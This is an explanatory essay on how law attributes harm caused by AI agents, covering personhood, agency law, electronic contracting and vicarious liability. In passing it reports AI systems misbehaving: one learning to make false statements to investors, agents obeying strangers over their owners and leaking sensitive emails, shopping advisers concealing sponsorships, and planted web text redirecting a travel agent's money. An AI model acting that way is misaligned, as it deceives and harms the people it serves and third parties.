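# How the law attributes harm done by or to machines, and how it applies to AI agents

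## What does it mean to attribute a machine's harm to a person?

Attribution in law means treating an act, a state of mind or a loss as belonging to a person. Courts do this so often that it goes unnoticed. For example, a judge may order an employer to pay because its delivery driver ran someone over, or find that a company knew its accounts were false because its finance director knew. In both examples, a human did the act or had the knowledge. When a machine does the harm, the court has to start from something that can neither owe nor know anything, and the more the machine decides for itself, the more reasoning the court needs to connect the harm to a person.

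An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems. It makes many decisions, with little human direction of each step. Lawyers were already using the word "agent" for a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control, so "legal agent" is the safer term for that role.

### Persons and things

Most legal systems distinguish between subjects, who hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) trace this distinction to ancient Rome and the early common law, and report that AI systems are objects wherever the law has settled the question. They write that when an object does harm, the law normally holds a subject responsible, such as the manufacturer of the goods or the owner of the animal. Otherwise, the event is an "act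 of God" and nobody is held responsible.

A legal person need not be human. Companies are legal persons too, though legislators create them and can abolish them. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of capacities to own property, make contracts, owe obligations, sue and be sued. Different persons can hold different bundles, and temples in India and a river in New Zealand have some form of legal personality. In 2017 Saudi Arabia announced citizenship for a robot called Sophia, which some commentators saw as a bid for publicity. Idaho and Utah have barred AI personhood by statute (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026).

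The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has given the most recent considered view in England. According to *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce took the position in its 2026 statement on AI harms that an AI has no legal personhood and so cannot itself be liable. The statement does not bind any court, but the firm expects judges to find it persuasive.

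A thing cannot claim damages either, because it owns nothing that a wrongdoer could take. The D.C. Circuit, a US appeals court, considered the same incapacity in a copyright case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a work with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author, and the court upheld the refusal to register it. According to Mondaq's *DC Circuit holds that human authorship is required as a matter of statutory law*, one of the court's reasons was that an author owns the copyright and machines cannot own property.

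### Outward and inward

Attribution runs in two directions, and one car park can illustrate both. In 1964 Francis Thornton drove into a new automatic car park in the City of London. There was no attendant. A light turned green, a machine issued a ticket, and a mechanism carried his car to an upper floor. Three hours later, he was severely injured in an accident while putting his belongings in the boot. The trial judge found him and the company equally to blame and awarded him a little over £3,637. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd* (1970), before the England and Wales Court of Appeal, the company accepted its share of the fault and argued only that the small print protected it, but it lost. This is outward attribution, in which a person is held responsible for harm that comes from an automated operation.

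Now suppose that Thornton had backed into the ticket machine and crushed it. The company, not the machine, would have a claim against him, because it owned the machine and would have to pay for another. The damage to the machine would matter only as evidence of how much the company had lost. This is inward attribution, and it is obvious for ordinary property.

### The vocabulary of liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. The most important tort for accidents is negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, failed to meet it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. Under strict liability the claimant need not show carelessness, so the maker of a defective product may have to pay however careful it was. A crime is a wrong that the state prosecutes and punishes. Most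 crimes, and some torts, also require a mental element, a state of mind such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. For example, a witness who says something untrue in court commits perjury only if he knew it was false or did not believe it.

The Law Commission uses an imagined household robot to examine how negligence applies. The robot's makers have followed every applicable standard and designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it has never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. One day, while cleaning, it injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. The system may have classed the child as rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the child were incapacitated.

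The makers would argue that no one could have foreseen this harm. The Commission sees a problem with that defence, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable and the claimant does not have to show that anyone foresaw the exact mechanism. A robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. The makers' better argument is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If a court agrees, the family recovers nothing in negligence. The Commission uses the term "liability gaps" for cases where no person is liable for what an AI system does, and adds that a gap need not be a defect, since careful humans also cause harm for which no one is liable.

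### Placing the act, the state of mind and the loss

A court may need to attribute any of these to someone, and they do not become difficult at the same rate.

These attributions are all easy with a vending machine. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch 2025) uses it as the model of traditional software: the customer inserts a coin and presses a button, and the machine dispenses a drink. In *Thornton*, Lord Denning had to decide who makes the contractual offer when a machine issues the ticket. He held that the proprietor makes it by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. The small print failed because the ticket arrived after the contract was made. The proprietor's intentions are on the notice beside the slot, and anyone who feeds the machine metal washers cheats the proprietor.

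When a car is on cruise control, it is arguable whether the driver commits the act of speeding. New Jersey police clocked Milton Packin at 69 miles per hour in a 50 zone. He testified that he had set the cruise control at 50 and that the car "took off", and he argued that he was not driving and had not meant to speed. In *State v. Packin* (1969), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey rejected both arguments. It held that a motorist who entrusts the car to an automatic device is still driving it, and that Packin could have slowed the car by touching the brake.

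Keith Baker was convicted in Kansas of driving at 77 in a 55 mph zone. He offered to prove that his cruise control had stuck, and that he had hit the off button, hit the coast button and tapped the brakes without immediate success. The Court of Appeals of Kansas upheld his conviction in *State v. Baker* (1977). It distinguished the sudden failure of brakes or a throttle, which are essential to any car, from the failure of a device to which the driver "has voluntarily delegated partial control". The court reasoned that Baker caused the speeding because he had chosen to delegate that control.

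It would be a stretch to conclude from these cases that anyone who delegates a task to an AI agent remains responsible for what it does. Neither offence had a mental element, so the judges only had to decide who had committed the act. If New Jersey had punished only intentional speeding, a driver who had set the dial to 50 would have had a fairly good defence. Cruise control also does only one thing, which the driver chose, and the driver is sitting in the car while it does it.

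In *B2C2 v Quoine*, the Singapore courts had to decide whose state of mind counts when programs make a contract. Trading programs had made seven exchanges of cryptocurrency at an abnormal rate, in B2C2's favour, because of a programming error at the exchange, Quoine. Quoine reversed the trades the next day and pleaded mistake. That defence depended on whether B2C2 knew that the other side was mistaken, but no human at B2C2 had been involved when the programs dealt. The trial judge, quoted at length in SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019), reasoned that the relevant state of mind for a blender is that of the cook who switched it on, while for trading software it is that of the programmer when writing the program. On appeal in 2020, the judges held that the programmer's knowledge counts from the programming up to the moment of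 contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains.

RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the court looks to the programmer's state of mind because the programmer sets the parameters and the algorithm generally does only what it was programmed to do. The trial judge confined his ruling to "deterministic" programs for the same reason. If a program is not deterministic, it is much less clear whose mind a court should examine.

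### What an AI agent does differently

The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination within the budget, books flights and a hotel through a web browser and puts the boarding passes in the traveller's digital wallet. It may negotiate the room price with the hotel's AI agent. Nobody wrote a rule for each of these choices. Mishcon de Reya's earlier *AI and liability*, on the draft of the Taskforce's statement, says such technology has unpredictable output, opaque reasoning and results that the user has limited power to control. According to the draft, lawyers are uneasy because English private law had never had to deal with autonomy except in humans.

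Mukherjee and Chang imagine a case in which even the act is hard to attribute to a person. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several subordinate agents, which copy proprietary and copyrighted material on a large scale. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer knew nothing of the request. Mukherjee and Chang think the user's instruction is too general and too remote to count as the act of copying. A court might reject this argument, as the New Jersey judges rejected Packin's, but it would have to explain what corresponds to the brake in this case.

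The mental element is harder to attribute. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a company leaves all its messages to investors to an AI system, which learns that false statements sell better and starts making them. English law makes it a crime to induce investment by knowingly or recklessly making false statements. The company's staff read none of the messages, so it is hard to say that the company knew they were false. Recklessness requires being aware of a risk and taking it unreasonably, and a company that had tested the system well might not meet either condition. Possibly nobody has committed the offence, even though investors put in money because of false statements.

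The concept of loss is easier to apply. If a stranger plants text on a web page that makes the holiday agent send the traveller's money elsewhere, the traveller can point to the missing money. But the planted text might only make the agent work all night on the stranger's own project. The travel company would then be billed for the computing and the traveller would get no holiday, although no one's property would be damaged.

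### The people in the chain

The holiday example involves five roles. The developer builds the model or the agent. The deployer, perhaps a travel company, uses it in a service, and the user gives it the task. The platform is the business on whose system the agent acts, such as the hotel's booking site. The injured third party is someone harmed without having agreed to any of this, such as a guest whose reservation the agent cancels to free a room. One firm can fill several of these roles or share a role with other firms.

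Control over an AI system can be split among several parties. The Law Commission describes a hospital diagnostic system built by a contractor on another company's model and adjusted with data prepared by a specialist supplier. The healthcare provider can switch the system off but had little say in its design, while the data supplier may have influenced the diagnosis more than anyone without ever meeting a patient. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce's statement suggests that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

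Scholars disagree about how much trouble this makes for existing law. Mukherjee and Chang argue that tort law is built for either a simple tool under someone's control or a person responsible for their own actions, and that an AI agent is neither. Herbosch answers this kind of argument by saying that AI largely resembles traditional products, that doctors' patients have long faced similar problems in proving causation, and that targeted refinements to the law are enough. Both sides could be right about different links, since a rule that works well for deciding who bears a loss may be useless for attributing an intention. An AI agent's intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has made it urgent to work out, doctrine by doctrine, which links hold when a person sets the goal and the system chooses how to pursue it.

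## Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Agency law covers people who set a goal and leave someone else to choose the means. When a homeowner engages a broker to sell a house, or a company sends a buyer to a trade fair, the contracts the broker or buyer makes can bind the homeowner or company. Users now give software the same kind of task, which raises the question of whether the software can be an agent in law.

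American lawyers usually start with the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. Courts treat it as authoritative, though it is not a statute. It defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows another person (the agent) that they agree to the agent acting on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning the agent must put the principal's interests first.

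### The elements one by one

A principal and an agent must both be persons. Section 1.04 of the Restatement defines persons as human beings, organisations, governments and any other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. An AI agent cannot hold rights or owe obligations, so it does not qualify. In comment e to that section, the drafters wrote that a program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that for now "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". This is the tool view, under which the law treats whatever an AI agent does as the act of the person who uses or runs it. The legal scholar Noam Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2026) that the drafters' words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. He adds that they cited only one article in support and ignored earlier scholarship on the other side.

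Both parties must also consent. The user shows assent by typing in a task, but the software's consent is harder to establish. An AI agent may well answer "I'll take care of it", which would count as consent from a human. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that software cannot have a consensual relationship with anyone, because people just build it and launch it. There is a practical reason to agree with them. A human agent who consents takes on duties and may have to pay for breaking them, but an AI agent has nothing to pay with, so treating its answer as consent would change nobody's legal position.

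AI agents most resemble legal agents in acting on another's behalf. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks a system to book a flight home that lands before her daughter's recital, and to reschedule her dentist's appointment if the flight clashes with it. She delegates an outcome and leaves the steps to the system, much as she would with a human assistant.

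Control means that the principal can give instructions along the way and end the relationship. A user can usually do both. The control need not be perfect, and the Restatement's drafters remarked that "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Straying from its instructions therefore does not by itself take an AI agent outside the definition. But the user cannot control much of what steers it. Cheong and colleagues list the model's weights, the tools, the safety filters and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees. This differs from hiring a human broker, because no one can directly alter how a broker thinks.

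An AI agent therefore fails on personality and consent, however capable it becomes, but does fairly well on the other two elements, which helps explain why scholars keep returning to the question. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not legal agents, but suggests that dissenting views can be reconciled with it by recognizing that the case for applying agency rules grows stronger as systems become more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, argues almost the reverse. In his view, agency stops being useful just where AI poses the hardest problems, because a principal is not responsible for acts beyond the agent's authority.

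### Authority and ratification

Actual authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. It includes things the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl imagine a boss who tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over others at $100 and $75. This is probably within the assistant's authority, since the errand is urgent and the boss hasn't said how to do it.

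This test is hard to apply to software. A court can ask a human assistant what he believed and then decide whether the belief was reasonable, but Kolt notes that what an AI agent "believes" is a difficult and controversial question. A court could instead ask what a reasonable human would have understood from the same prompt, which is a question it could at least decide.

Apparent authority depends on what the third party believes. If the principal's words or conduct lead a supplier to reasonably believe that the agent may place an order, the order binds the principal even if the principal privately told the agent not to place it. The belief must come from something the principal said or did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

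A principal can ratify a deal that an agent made without authority. If the principal learns the material facts and then accepts the deal, in words or by keeping the benefits, the law treats the agent as having had authority from the start. The principal cannot ratify only part of the deal.

### A $50,000 order

Suppose a café chain tells its buyer to spend up to $5,000 on ovens, and she orders $50,000 worth. She has no actual authority to place the order, because she knows the limit. If the supplier has only her word that she is authorized, she has no apparent authority either, and the chain owes nothing under the contract. The supplier can still sue the buyer herself, because a person who deals as an agent implicitly promises that she has authority.

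The result would change if the chain had given her the title of head of purchasing, or had paid for similar orders before without complaint. The supplier could then reasonably believe that she had authority, so the chain would owe the full price and could try to recover its loss from her. The chain would also owe the full price if it found out about the order and resold the ovens, because that would ratify the order.

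If an AI agent places the order instead, its authority is irrelevant under the tool view. The order is the chain's own, as if a manager had typed an extra zero, and the limit in the prompt does not affect the supplier's claim. The chain has to pay unless ordinary contract law excuses it, for example because the supplier had reason to know that the order was a mistake.

The two approaches differ most when the supplier had only the agent's own claim that it was authorized. Agency rules would then free the chain from liability and leave the supplier with nobody to sue, because the AI agent has no money to back its promise of authority. The tool view would make the chain pay. That seems better here, because the chain chose to use the software and could have put a limit on the payment card, whereas the supplier could do neither.

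In practice, agency rules and the tool view may differ little. An AI agent often orders through its user's account and with the user's stored card, and a supplier who sees both has good reason to think that the user authorized the order. A court that applied agency rules by analogy might find apparent authority on those facts and reach the same result as under the tool view.

The company that provides the software could instead be the legal agent. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out this possibility for AI agents that carry out transactions. The customer would be the principal, so a provider whose system overspent would have exceeded its own authority, unless the customer ratified the purchase. This solves the problem of legal personality and gives the café chain someone solvent to pursue.

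Agency law does not fit every AI product. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, describes a fictitious literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch authors' books to publishers. LitAI is plausibly the author's legal agent. But a passenger who asks an airline's own AI agent for a cheap seat is at best a third party dealing with the airline, even though the software is helping her. If a user has a coding tool update his blog, the draft concludes that there is no agency at all, because the tool works under his name. Providers can also use their terms of service to narrow customers' remedies.

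### The statutes on electronic contracts

Legislators settled the basic contract question long before AI agents existed, without making software a legal agent. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for US states, and according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. The Act calls a program that starts an action or responds to one without human review an "electronic agent". The name is misleading, since the drafters' comments describe such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters thought that programs might one day act autonomously as well as automatically, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

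Section 14 is the central rule. Under Minnesota's version, reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the terms they reached. A program and a human can also form a contract, for instance when the human clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the sale. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

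So the café chain cannot get out of the order by saying that no human saw it. Section 10, on errors, would not help it much either. That section lets an individual undo certain slips, such as typing 100 for 10, when dealing with another party's program. Applying it to a bad decision by the buyer's own software would be a stretch.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model trade laws for countries to enact, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024. The UN Information Service (2024) describes it as covering AI and deals between machines. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing actions carried out by an automated system. If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that a party cannot avoid this only because "the outcome was unexpected".

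That last rule covers delegated autonomy, and it would defeat the café chain's most natural excuse. But under Article 8, in outline, the supplier could not rely on the order if the chain could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the chain did not expect it. An order for ten times a small customer's usual amount might meet both conditions. The Model Law has force only where a country enacts it, and its phrase "the person who uses the system" is ambiguous. When a traveller gives a task to an agent that a travel company runs, both the traveller and the company could be said to use it.

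### How judges have handled it

These statutes cover how programs can form a contract but leave mistake to the general law. Mistake was the issue in *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. B2C2's programmer had set a fallback price of ten bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program could not find market prices. When a fault at Quoine's exchange left the market almost empty, the program sold ether at that price, about 250 times the going rate. The court considered what the programmer knew up to the time the contract was made. The majority found that he had not known or foreseen that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake, so B2C2 was entitled to keep its gains.

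Lord Mance alone dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. In his view, such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test gives odd results when applied to an AI agent. The people who trained the model never thought about ovens, and the supplier who put a sales agent to work never saw the café's order. If the court has to find someone who actually knew of the mistake, it will rarely find anyone, and almost every absurd bargain between two AI agents will stand. Lord Mance's question would be easier to apply because it does not require that anyone actually knew of the mistake. But his was a minority view, and the case concerned programs that followed fixed rules.

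*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was about a false statement by an airline's chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

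*Moffatt* is weak authority on AI agents, though people often cite it as a ruling on them. The sum was small, the tribunal's decisions do not bind courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Air Canada would probably have lost under agency rules too, since a company can hardly disown the answers of someone it puts at its enquiry desk. The case does show that a business can expect little sympathy if it blames its software.

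In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged legal agent was a company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and had been rejected every time. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, but the federal statutes on job discrimination define "employer" to include an employer's agents.

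In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims go ahead on that basis. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She stressed that, on his account, the software took part in the decision and did not just apply the employers' criteria by rote. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claims to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

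The reasoning in *Mobley* resembles the Stanford proposal. The software's autonomy helps to make its vendor a legal agent, but does not make the software one. This reasoning may not apply to contracts or accidents, because the judge was interpreting the word "agent" in anti-discrimination statutes, and an employer's liability for torts follows its own rules.

### Can agency law keep an AI agent in line?

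Agency law also regulates how the agent treats the principal. Kolt uses this part of the law as a guide to what can go wrong with AI agents, without claiming that it applies to them directly.

A human agent must tell the principal about facts that matter to the task. Kolt is concerned that researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. He is also concerned about discretion, and borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user does not specify which products to sell, whom to target or which sales tactics are off limits. A human agent would have to work out what the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes ask.

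The third is loyalty. Kolt sees only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an agent could use a customer's confidential information for marketing or to train another model without the customer asking for either.

For human agents, the law backs up these duties with rewards, supervision and penalties. Kolt doubts that any of these transfers well to AI agents. An AI agent is not by default motivated by money or the threat of prison, and it may act too fast for a person to supervise. Programming it to value its own money might make fines work, but Kolt, citing Matthew Oliver, notes that this would also create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent.

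Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, think this search for punishments is a mistake. Agency law relies on threats of punishment because people cannot be controlled directly, whereas engineers can prevent software from doing something. Much of their argument rests on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program make requests of another. An AI agent that wants to buy something through a shop's API has to send the right information in the right form, and the shop's system then checks with the bank whether the customer can pay.

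They imagine Marla, a historian who tells an AI agent to buy anything about an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. It finds a book at $24 million, a price that two competing pricing programs actually produced on Amazon in 2011. The agent tries to buy the book, but the price exceeds Marla's credit limit and the bank declines the purchase, so no court has to decide whether the agent had authority.

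This argument is persuasive for the $24 million book, but less so for the ovens. A café chain may have a credit line well above $50,000, and the bank doesn't know about the $5,000 limit in the prompt. The limit protects the chain only if somebody builds it into the payment step. Desai and Riedl also acknowledge that OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, can execute any command a person could type there, so it can get around barriers that rely on it not knowing about other APIs.

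They are also optimistic that engineers can make software that keeps its user informed and has little room to disobey. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) that suggest otherwise. In one, a stranger asked an AI agent to do something with its owner's files. The agent recognised that it should consult the owner but complied without doing so. In another, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent.

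### Divided loyalty

Even if an AI agent followed every instruction, there would still be a question of whose instructions they were. Cheong and colleagues argue that agency law assumes one principal and one agent, while several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour. One trains the model, another may host it, and a third builds it into a product and writes the system prompt. The user comes after them and sees the least of what shapes the agent's behaviour. The provider of an AI agent can also do something close to editing its reasoning, which a business partner who bribes a human broker cannot do.

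They support this with a test by Wu and colleagues (2026) of 23 language models acting as shopping advisers. Most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship from the user. Some promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt. A human broker who did this would be in clear breach of the duty of loyalty.

The number of parties does not by itself rule out agency. The Restatement has rules for agents with several principals and for agents who appoint other agents, and courts apply them by examining each pair of parties in turn. If the principals' interests conflict, the rules require all of them to give informed consent, which a user who cannot read the system prompt cannot do.

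Christina Lee, a legal scholar at George Washington University, calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals", because they keep extensive but hidden influence over software that supposedly acts for the user (*AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, 2025). She argues that agency law currently has no adequate way to deal with shadow principals, and that lawyers should rework its tools rather than abandon them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the phrase more broadly, for developers, platforms and advertisers.

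Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as an agent could lead to legal personality for it, which would protect the companies behind it from liability. Lee's approach need not have that effect, since it focuses on those companies. Suppose a provider's travel-booking software steers a customer to a more expensive hotel because the hotel pays the provider a secret commission. If the provider counts as the customer's legal agent, taking the commission is a breach of loyalty, and the customer can claim the commission even if the room was worth the price. If the software is only a tool that the customer chose to use, she has to show that the provider broke a promise in its terms of service or violated consumer law.

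## Can a company be vicariously liable for its AI agent?

Someone who makes a contract through a company's AI agent can sue the company on the contract. A stranger whom the agent harms has no contract and must rely on tort law. If a human employee had caused the harm, the stranger could usually sue the employer without showing that the employer did anything wrong. This is vicarious liability, which American lawyers also call respondeat superior ("let the master answer"). Companies now give AI agents work that employees used to do, which raises the question of whether the same rule applies to the agents.

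### How the doctrine works

The claimant must show that the worker had a relationship with the company such as employment, that the worker committed a tort, and that the tort was connected to the job. Suppose a courier firm's driver looks at his phone on his round and hits a cyclist. The firm has to pay, even if it trained him well and banned phones in the cab. The driver is liable too, but the cyclist will normally sue the firm because it has insurance.

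Many disputes are about the connection between the wrong and the employment. In the United States, the employee must have acted within the "scope of employment". Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, this covers work the employer assigned and any course of conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer, so the result depends partly on the employee's intent.

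Judges have long distinguished a detour from a frolic. If the driver hits the cyclist on a short detour to buy a sandwich, the firm will usually still be liable. If he hits her while taking the van to the seaside for the weekend, that is a frolic, and she can sue only him. The word "frolic" comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), where Baron Parke told an English jury that a master is liable for a servant who leaves his route while on the master's business, but not for one "on a frolic of his own".

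The UK Supreme Court restated the English test in *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023). A court first decides whether the relationship was one of employment or akin to it. It then decides whether the wrong was so closely connected with the worker's authorised activities that it can fairly be treated as done in the course of the employment.

Two cases against the supermarket chain Morrisons show how this works. In the first, a petrol station attendant swore at a customer, followed him to his car and beat him, and the Supreme Court held Morrisons liable in 2016. In the second, an internal auditor whose job was to pass payroll data to the outside auditors put the data of almost 100,000 colleagues online to pursue a vendetta against the company. The court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not liable.

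### The missing tort

The connection between the wrong and the work may be easier to show for an AI agent than for a human employee, because the agent has no time off and, as far as anyone knows, no personal grudges. But vicarious liability also requires a tort, since it makes one person liable for a wrong that another has committed. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes no duty of care, so it cannot commit a tort for which its deployer would be vicariously liable.

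The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does or fails to do, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a member of the expert group behind the statement. An employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee commits a tort while using AI. For example, an engineering firm would be vicariously liable if its engineer carelessly passed on an AI system's faulty calculation, just as it would if he had made the mistake with a calculator.

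The taskforce has official backing but no power to make law. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes it as a LawTech UK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice. The statement sets out existing law on unintended harm and proposes no reforms. It leaves out data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. There is also little other guidance, as a Solicitors Journal survey of the common law found no decision directly on who is legally responsible for an AI agent.

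An employer can be vicariously liable even when the victim cannot sue the employee. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a wife was hurt through her husband's carelessness while both worked for the same employer. Spouses could not then sue each other in tort, but the Court of Appeal still made the employer pay because the husband had owed his wife a duty of care and broken it. An AI agent cannot be sued either, but it also owes no duty of care, so it commits no breach for which a company could be vicariously liable.

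In the 1950s, the English judge Lord Denning argued that an employer is liable because it has broken its own duty through its employee. On that theory, a court would need only an act it can attribute to the employer, and it could perhaps attribute a machine's movements as well as a driver's. The House of Lords rejected the theory in *Staveley Iron & Chemical Co v Jones* (1956) and required a wrong by the employee.

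The absence of a tort by the AI agent matters little when someone at the company is at fault. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis 2021) describes poster sellers on Amazon Marketplace who agreed to fix prices. One seller's program undercut the cheapest competitor outside the agreement, and the other's matched that price. The programs largely ran the scheme, but executives had set it up, so prosecutors could charge them and attribute the crime to their companies in the usual way.

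The situation is different when no human has clearly done wrong. In 2015 an assembly robot at a car plant went into an area it was not supposed to enter and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis points out that he could not simply allege that one of them had killed her, and had to look for an earlier careless act that led to her death. Large teams write the software for such machines, and they often do not work for the company that uses it. Harm may also result from the interaction of one firm's program, another's hardware and a third's use of them.

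### Three ways to extend it

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that the humans in control of an AI system should be strictly liable for the damage it does, even if the machine has committed no tort. She compares AI systems to "judgment-proof" workers, who have too little money to be worth suing. In her example, a security robot runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping mall's car park. The mall pays because it owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it from a distance. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the mall and the designer share the liability.

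The comparison understates the problem. A cyclist hit by a penniless driver could win a judgment against him, even if it would be worth nothing, because the driver has committed a tort, whereas the robot has not. Lior accepts near the end of the article that the human principal is technically "primarily liable", not vicariously liable. She is therefore proposing a new rule of strict liability and defending it with the old reasons for vicarious liability. She later wrote, in *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), that AI has yet to displace respondeat superior, which is true as long as there is a human wrongdoer.

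Companies already act through their employees, and Diamantis would have courts recognise that they also act through algorithms if they have substantial control over them and claim substantial benefits from them. The claimant would still have to prove any mental state that the law requires, which Diamantis sees as an advantage over strict liability. If a lender's algorithm turned down an applicant because of her race, the rejection would count as the lender's own act, but that alone would not prove that the lender meant to discriminate.

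*Employed Algorithms* (2022) went further, arguing that a company should be liable for an algorithm it "employs" as if the algorithm were a human employee. That brings back the problem of the missing tort, since a court would have to decide what it means for software to be negligent. He seems to have since become less confident about the available solutions. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) sets out criteria for any such scheme, including good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption, and finds that most existing models fail them.

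In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) suggest that because AI programs have no intentions, courts should presume that they intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and otherwise use objective standards such as reasonable care. The law already treats people this way in many areas. For example, a contract means what a reasonable person would take it to mean, whatever the signatory privately thought.

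Ayres and Balkin argue that when the law does examine a person's actual state of mind, the best reason is usually to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because otherwise people might censor themselves for fear of prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. Ayres and Balkin conclude that people generally should not get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

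Ayres and Balkin are less clear about whose conduct the court should measure. Suppose a payroll company has tested its AI agent thoroughly, and one night the agent deletes a client's records in a way that no competent clerk would. The company is liable if the court compares the agent with a clerk, but may not be if the court examines how carefully the company tested and supervised the agent. Only the comparison with a clerk would supply the tort by the agent that vicarious liability requires. Ayres and Balkin mostly seem to favour examining the company. When a language model falsely says that someone committed crimes, they compare it to a badly designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist.

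### Do the reasons carry over?

Lawyers usually justify vicarious liability by pointing to the employer's control, its benefit from the work, its greater ability to pay damages and the incentives liability creates. These reasons do not apply equally well to AI agents.

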